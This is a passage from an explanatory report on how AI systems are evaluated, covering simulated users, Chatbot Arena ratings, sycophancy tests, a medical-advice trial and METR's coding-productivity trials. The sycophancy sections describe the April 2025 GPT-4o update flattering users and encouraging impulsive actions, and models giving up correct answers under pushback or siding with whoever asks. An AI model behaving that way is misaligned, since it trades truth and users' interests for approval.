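An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. So two developers who use different simulators could report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

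Seshadri and colleagues also argue that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On the tasks it had never solved, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. Chance explains some of this. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks chosen because the agent failed every attempt tend to look easier when repeated. Chance is a harder explanation to apply to the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where success fell to 39% with people, although three tasks are a very small sample. The average across all six levels differed little, at 45% with people and 50% in the simulated runs used to choose the tasks.

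That average combines groups of customers with very different success rates. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and in 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over it was 19 points, though the African American Vernacular English group had only 22 participants of that age. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. A benchmark with one simulated user does not show whether an agent serves some customers worse than others.

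Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough to make it realistic. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do. With these instructions, the agent's success rates with the simulator were further from its success rates with people than before.

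Neither study shows whether simulation ranks agents incorrectly, because each had people talk to only one agent. If a simulator raised every agent's score by ten points, the ranking would stay the same. Agents that cope well with vague or irritated customers would probably move up the ranking if people replaced the simulator, but confirming this would require testing several agents with both. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of tasks. Such checks matter for other uses of simulation too, since simulated users also failed to predict how real people fared in a trial of medical advice.

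### What customers thought of the result

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task. The participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and they considered 33% of the conversations that it passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were thus about equally likely to report success whether the database was right or wrong. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance also hardly differed between passed and failed conversations.

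This doesn't mean that the grader was wrong 70.6% of the time. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent refunded the wrong card, and they have little reason to object if it breaks a rule in their favour. Some of the grader's rejections were probably mistaken, though, because the study used the original tasks with their faulty answer keys. A company needs to know whether its agent followed the rules and whether its customers were satisfied, but an end-state grader checks only the first.

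Having a language model fill in the survey wouldn't solve the problem. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale. It was also slightly less likely than people to mark the task as completed.

The survey also didn't cover whether customers understood what the agent had done. Under the shop's policy, a customer who changes the items in a pending order can no longer cancel it or change it again. The agent must therefore make sure beforehand that the customer has listed every item they want to change. An agent that skips this step but makes the requested change still passes, and the customer may learn of this restriction only when they try to cancel.

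## Chatbot Arena, user ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as how to word an apology, have no single correct answer, so developers often ask users which answer they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, turns such votes into a ranking of models. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. OpenAI used its own users' ratings both to train models and to test them, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the updated model flattered people.

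### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled A and B. They can send as many further messages as they like, then vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people can't judge a model by its reputation.

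A ranking by share of votes won would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The leaderboard shows them on a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. For a lead of d points, the formula becomes

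P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%, of votes, so voters would still prefer the lower-rated model about a third of the time. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win only 51.4%.

The method also predicts the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A wins two thirds of its votes against B, its odds of winning are 2 to 1, which is a lead of about 120 points. If B does equally well against C, A should lead C by about 240 points and win 80% of the time. This works only if the votes concern similar prompts. If people compared A with B mainly on programming and B with C mainly on poetry, the prediction for A and C could be badly wrong.

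The ratings are also purely relative, so a high one doesn't mean that a model's answers are correct.

### Private tests and unequal access to data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. Their main complaint was that a few large developers privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best result. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

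Every rating has some sampling error, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, tried this on a small scale by entering one Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

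LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who tests several copies can keep the one that scores highest by chance. LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had simply chosen how much the simulated versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new people voted on the released model.

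Even with new votes, private testing still helps a developer find the version that voters actually like best. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers identify their best models, but whether it is good depends on why voters like that version.

Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received most of the data. They estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, got 29.7% between them. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%.

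To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with a language model judging the answers instead of human voters. Without Arena data, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. The result is still decent evidence that a developer can train a model to do well on the site's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

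Both sides had something at stake. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025.

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed changes. It publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing though only 47 were officially retired. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has given more weight to rare comparisons since July 2025. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. But Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions privately and see the results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private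 versions at a time.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters often can't tell whether an answer is right, but they can see at once that it is long and neatly laid out. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, the new model is

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ × (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

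Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, L is the length of its answer, and γ is the effect of length. The program estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-word difference count for more between two short answers than between two long ones. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ accounts for that advantage and the strengths no longer include it.

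Length had a far larger effect than headings, bold type or lists. After the correction, the small model GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first place on hard prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may go too far, because extra length sometimes makes an answer better, for instance when it explains each step of a calculation.

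Arena later added emojis and tone to the analysis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Meta's Llama 4 shows how a developer can take advantage of such preferences. An experimental version reached second place in April 2025 with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public gave plainer answers. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" for human preference.

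Sycophancy differs from a cheerful tone in that it means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Separate evidence suggests that people reward sycophancy too. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters, and models trained to predict their choices, often rated sycophantic answers above truthful corrections.

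### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations.

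Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That is plausible, since people sometimes give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. But OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

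Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update offline on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Those with the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly raised sycophancy.

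None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update on the strength of good test results, despite a few experts' vague unease.

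The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If a model has learned to earn approval by agreeing with people, a test that measures approval will show an improvement.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

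OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. Neither account includes figures on how sycophantic the model was or how strongly the A/B test favoured it.

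### Testing for sycophancy

The simplest tests use questions with known answers. In SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, the model answers a question about mathematics or medicine, and a scripted user then objects. The objection comes in four strengths, from a plain "I think you are wrong" to one that cites an invented source. A change from a right answer to a wrong one counts as regressive sycophancy, and a change from wrong to right counts as progressive. Both matter because a model that never changed its answer would show no regressive sycophancy but would also ignore users who were right.

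The results depend heavily on what the scripted user says. SycEval reported that models gave in more often when the user objected before the answer than when the user objected after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that SycEval's weaker early objections also named an alternative answer, while the late ones did not. They tested three small open-weight models in five setups and found that naming an answer made the models follow the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often. When early and late objections both named an answer, the models gave in less often to the early ones in three of the five setups, the reverse of SycEval's result.

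Where a prompt tells a model how to format its reply can affect how often the model gives way to an objection. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, one model gave way 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. A benchmark that uses a single script could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

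Questions about people's own lives have no answer key, and a model can flatter someone while contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did nothing wrong, it may be telling them what they hoped to hear. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top comment blamed the poster, but GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up and said they had done nothing wrong. Across 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the poster, eight models said the poster was not in the wrong 42% of the time on average.

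Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with people on about 3,000 requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample. The 2026 version of *ELEPHANT* tested 11 models and found that they protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did.

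These gaps don't show how much of the models' behaviour was harmful. Sympathy is often appropriate, and strangers on the internet can be needlessly harsh. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human answers as correct, and the top comment on Reddit is only a rough guide to who was at fault.

Researchers can get around this by giving the model the same conflict twice, told once by each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs. If the model tells both narrators that they were not in the wrong, it has probably sided with whoever was asking. The test works without knowing who was really at fault. But sometimes neither person did anything wrong, so both answers are correct, and a rewritten story may leave out a detail that mattered.

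#### When agreement is warranted

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5. Agreeing with this user is sycophantic, but it is correct to agree with a user who says 6. A test that counts agreement would score both cases the same, so training a model to do well on it could make the model argue with people who are right.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions that together define sycophancy: the user gives some cue about what they want, the model shifts towards it, and the answer gets worse as a result. Evaluators can check for the shift by asking for feedback on the same essay with and without the words "I wrote this". It is harder to judge whether the answer has got worse. Kinder phrasing alone may make the feedback more useful to the author, but feedback that leaves out the essay's main flaw doesn't give the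 author what they asked for.

### What users like and what helps them

A vote or a thumbs-up records what a person thinks just after reading an answer. This is good evidence about things they can judge immediately, such as whether a joke is funny or an explanation is clear, but much weaker evidence about whether advice is good. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a café may enjoy an encouraging reply and rate it highly, and that rating stays in the training data even if the café fails a year later.

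*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared approval with other measures by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline got no special instructions. When a scripted user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the more sycophantic version 8.7%.

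In two further studies, about 400 people used one of the four versions, either to discuss political questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. But the final emails were of similar quality whichever version people used. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

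The studies don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, had no right answer, and the accuracy figures came from the separate scripted test. Participants may instead have disliked the way the accuracy-first version challenged them. They also rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the baseline, whose normal behaviour was already quite agreeable. In another of the scripted tests, the baseline sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time.

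## Trials with real users in medical advice and programming

Trials can show whether people get better results with an AI system than without it. Comparing users with non-users isn't enough, because people who choose to use AI may differ from the others in skill or in the work they do. A randomised trial decides by chance who uses AI, or for which tasks, so any difference in results should come from the AI or from luck. In one such trial, chatbots did not help members of the public decide what to do about medical symptoms. In another, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

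### Ten medical scenarios and four groups

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

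The three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got the second question right if they named any condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had to consult an assigned chatbot at least once per scenario. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

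When the models worked alone from the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of about 48% at most for the control group.

The chatbots made no measurable difference to how well people chose a course of action. About 43% of all answers were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. This result matters more for patients' safety than the result for naming conditions. Bean and colleagues write in a public summary that people "are better off" with online searches or their own judgement, but the trial supports this only for naming conditions.

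The models were also much weaker at this task by themselves. They chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, so even someone who followed their advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice. Llama 3 scored 48.8%, which was not significantly better than the people using it.

The gap between the models' 94.9% and the users' 34.5% probably exaggerates how much the users failed to understand. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a model that gives a long list has more chances to match than participants, who named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people answering the same question.

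### How the right answer got lost

To find out where things went wrong, Bean and colleagues checked how often a model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in a conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In the conversations, the models had only the information participants chose to type, and their average fell by about 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned something relevant.

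Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which kept the model from considering much else. The models also made mistakes. In a single conversation, one model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number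 to a participant in Britain.

Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o and got opposite advice. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. The different answers therefore had some basis, although Bean and colleagues treat them as an example of inconsistency. The first answer was still dangerous, because the other symptoms could also mean meningitis and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

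Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios. For each scenario and each of the three models, they compared the model's score on the relevant questions with how often its users named a correct condition, and then with how often they chose the correct course of action. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct.

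The exam scores also barely correlated with how well people did, but this finding is less certain. Some scenarios had very few matching questions, including six on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. With six questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 16 points, which is enough noise to hide a moderate correlation. Three models are also too few to show whether models with better exam scores generally help people more.

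Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge, ten times for each combination of scenario and model. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. The simulation reproduced some of the drop in performance, but simulated patients still did far better than real people.

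The simulation did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated and human success rates were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients' choice of action was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Like the simulated customers in τ-bench, the simulated patients were all played by one model and did not vary as people do.

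### How far the medical result reaches

The researchers registered their plan for the human trial in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They added the tests without human participants later. The trial's participants had no symptoms and earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to be careful than someone in pain. The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, so the trial can't show whether a frightened patient would describe the symptoms more fully or panic and misread the reply.

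The age of the models is a bigger limitation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, almost 16 months after the last participant had finished, and all three models it tested are now long out of date. Bean and colleagues call their result a lower bound on performance because newer models are likely to have more medical knowledge. That may not raise performance much, since the tested models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time. A model that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation might help more.

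According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients of a Boston clinic in a newer study talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and its suggested diagnoses included the one later confirmed in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six chats.

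This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can collect a useful medical history from people who are actually ill. The study took place at a single hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it. It doesn't overturn the Oxford result, because it had no comparison group and every patient was already about to see a doctor, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide whether they needed one.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

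METR ran its trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 developers to work on public projects they had contributed to for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

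Each developer listed real work that their project needed, in tasks of up to about two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, because it treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to forbid AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

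Randomising tasks instead of people means each developer works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. Fixing the tasks beforehand also avoids a problem with earlier trials in real workplaces, which counted lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise just because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers recorded their time until the work was finished, including time spent on any changes the project's reviewers asked for. The measure therefore includes cleanup that hidden tests don't measure, but not the reviewers' own time.

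In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The simple ratio of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. But the tasks on which chance allowed AI were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

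log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and the estimated change in time is e^b − 1. The forecasts are useful for this purpose because the developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, even though they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

The interval barely excludes zero, so the trial is moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not save them the 20% they thought it had.

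### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

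Screen recordings of 74 tasks are consistent with this account. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output or doing nothing visible. The recordings do not show how much each cause contributed, and Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to test so many explanations separately.

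The study found no clear sign that the slowdown came from unfamiliarity with the tools. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and only 44% had used it before. Developers with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with 16 people, such comparisons could easily miss a moderate learning effect, and they don't measure how an agent affects someone who has worked with one every day for a year.

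Becker and colleagues found evidence against several other objections. In 54 recordings, they saw only three cases of developers using AI when it wasn't allowed. Developers didn't use AI at all in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, so the 19% is the effect of allowing AI, not of using it on every task. The medical trial measured something slightly different, because people in its chatbot groups had to use the chatbot even if they would have preferred to search the web.

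Other trials from the same period or earlier found large gains. Becker and colleagues cite one in which developers with an AI assistant wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. The two results are compatible, and neither measures a general effect of AI on programming. A web server is a standard exercise that a model has probably seen many times in training, and the participants in that trial did not have years of experience with the code to draw on.

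In preliminary tests on several of these projects, early-2025 agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right by themselves, but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules.

### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results with a warning that they were unreliable.

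| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR's main worry, though, was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

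Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. If the developer submits all ten, the trial will measure an average saving of 31%. If the developer leaves out the three on which AI helps most, it will measure 10%, however carefully the researchers randomise the rest.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up mainly on the longest tasks, the tasks they do finish make work without AI look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

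METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the time saved. This seems right, but it depends on the developers' expectations being at least roughly correct, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. People who refuse to work without AI may gain less from it than they believe. Many developers also now let an agent work while they do something else, which makes it hard to decide how long a task took, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the estimates.

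People have drawn firmer conclusions than the data support. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain. METR's own descriptions of the data are not entirely consistent. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration", while the update calls the same data very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. METR bases its belief that developers gained more by early 2026 largely on what participants said in conversation.

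### Time saved and value gained

A second difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still divides the day equally, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests.

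With AI, the old day's work of four documents and four pull requests would take six hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 8/6 − 1 = 33% faster at it. The new day's work of four documents and eight pull requests would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 12/8 − 1 = 50%. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.7, a gain of 41%, which is between the other two figures.

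The three answers move further apart as AI gets better at some tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains under the same formula are 67%, 200% and 124%. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week is working much faster, but may never have wanted it enough to spend a week on it.

A trial that fixes the tasks beforehand measures time saved on those tasks. In METR's trials, developers chose tasks knowing that they might or might not have AI, so the list falls somewhere between the tasks they would choose without AI and those they would choose with it. Even if everyone follows the rules, the result doesn't measure the total value a developer gains from AI.

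Researchers can also ask workers about value directly. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed and a median gain of 1.4-fold to twofold in the value of their work, depending on how METR worded the question about value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own gain by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group.

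### Cost, delay and newer designs

Trials of skilled work are expensive. The developers in the 2025 trial worked for about 490 hours in total, so at $150 an hour their pay alone came to roughly $74,000. All the participants in the medical trial together earned under £3,000. As AI improves, comparisons without it also become more expensive, because researchers have to pay people to do slowly what an agent could do quickly. METR has considered shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it needs more people for the same precision, and even more developers might refuse to take part.

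Researchers can get around the refusals by using old measurements of people who worked without AI. The essay *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests reusing tasks on which researchers have already timed people, such as those used for METR's time horizon. But this gives up random assignment, so the people who did the tasks years ago may differ from today's participants. The tasks may also have entered models' training data.

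Company records cover far more work than a trial can. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, comparing firms before and after they adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them at other times. Coding productivity rose more than the firms' software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. METR's 2025 trial could not have detected such a bottleneck because it did not count reviewers' time. But firms choose when to adopt AI, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the result.

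METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave every participant AI, randomly assigning each to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script, which gives a model additional training, run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

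Every developer in this design works with AI, so those who depend on it have little reason to refuse to take part. They all do the same task, so they also can't hold back tasks on which AI helps most. But the result compares two models and doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. It also comes from one task, on which early improvements may be much easier to find than later ones. If progress slows towards the end of the eight hours, a small advantage in the final running time can look like a large reduction in the hours needed.

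## RE-Bench and research engineering compared with human experts

RE-Bench compares AI agents working alone with human experts, rather than measuring how much AI helps people. METR released it in November 2024 to give early warning of AI systems that could automate AI research. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, which METR calls environments. The agents of 2024 did worse than most of the experts who worked on the same environments for eight hours. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in nearly all of its attempts.

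### The seven environments

Each environment gives the agent a working but poor starting solution, a goal that a program can measure, and hardware to run experiments, ranging from an ordinary processor to six GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The environment's author also writes a reference solution, which the agent doesn't see. Neev Parikh of METR said in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that authors spent from a few days to about a week on these solutions.

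In one environment, the agent has to speed up a script that gives a language model additional training. The script copies the model, converts its format, trains it and saves the result. The agent may reorganise any of these steps, but the script must still do the same job. The grader checks this by comparing the new model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with those of a reference model. The total difference must stay below a limit.

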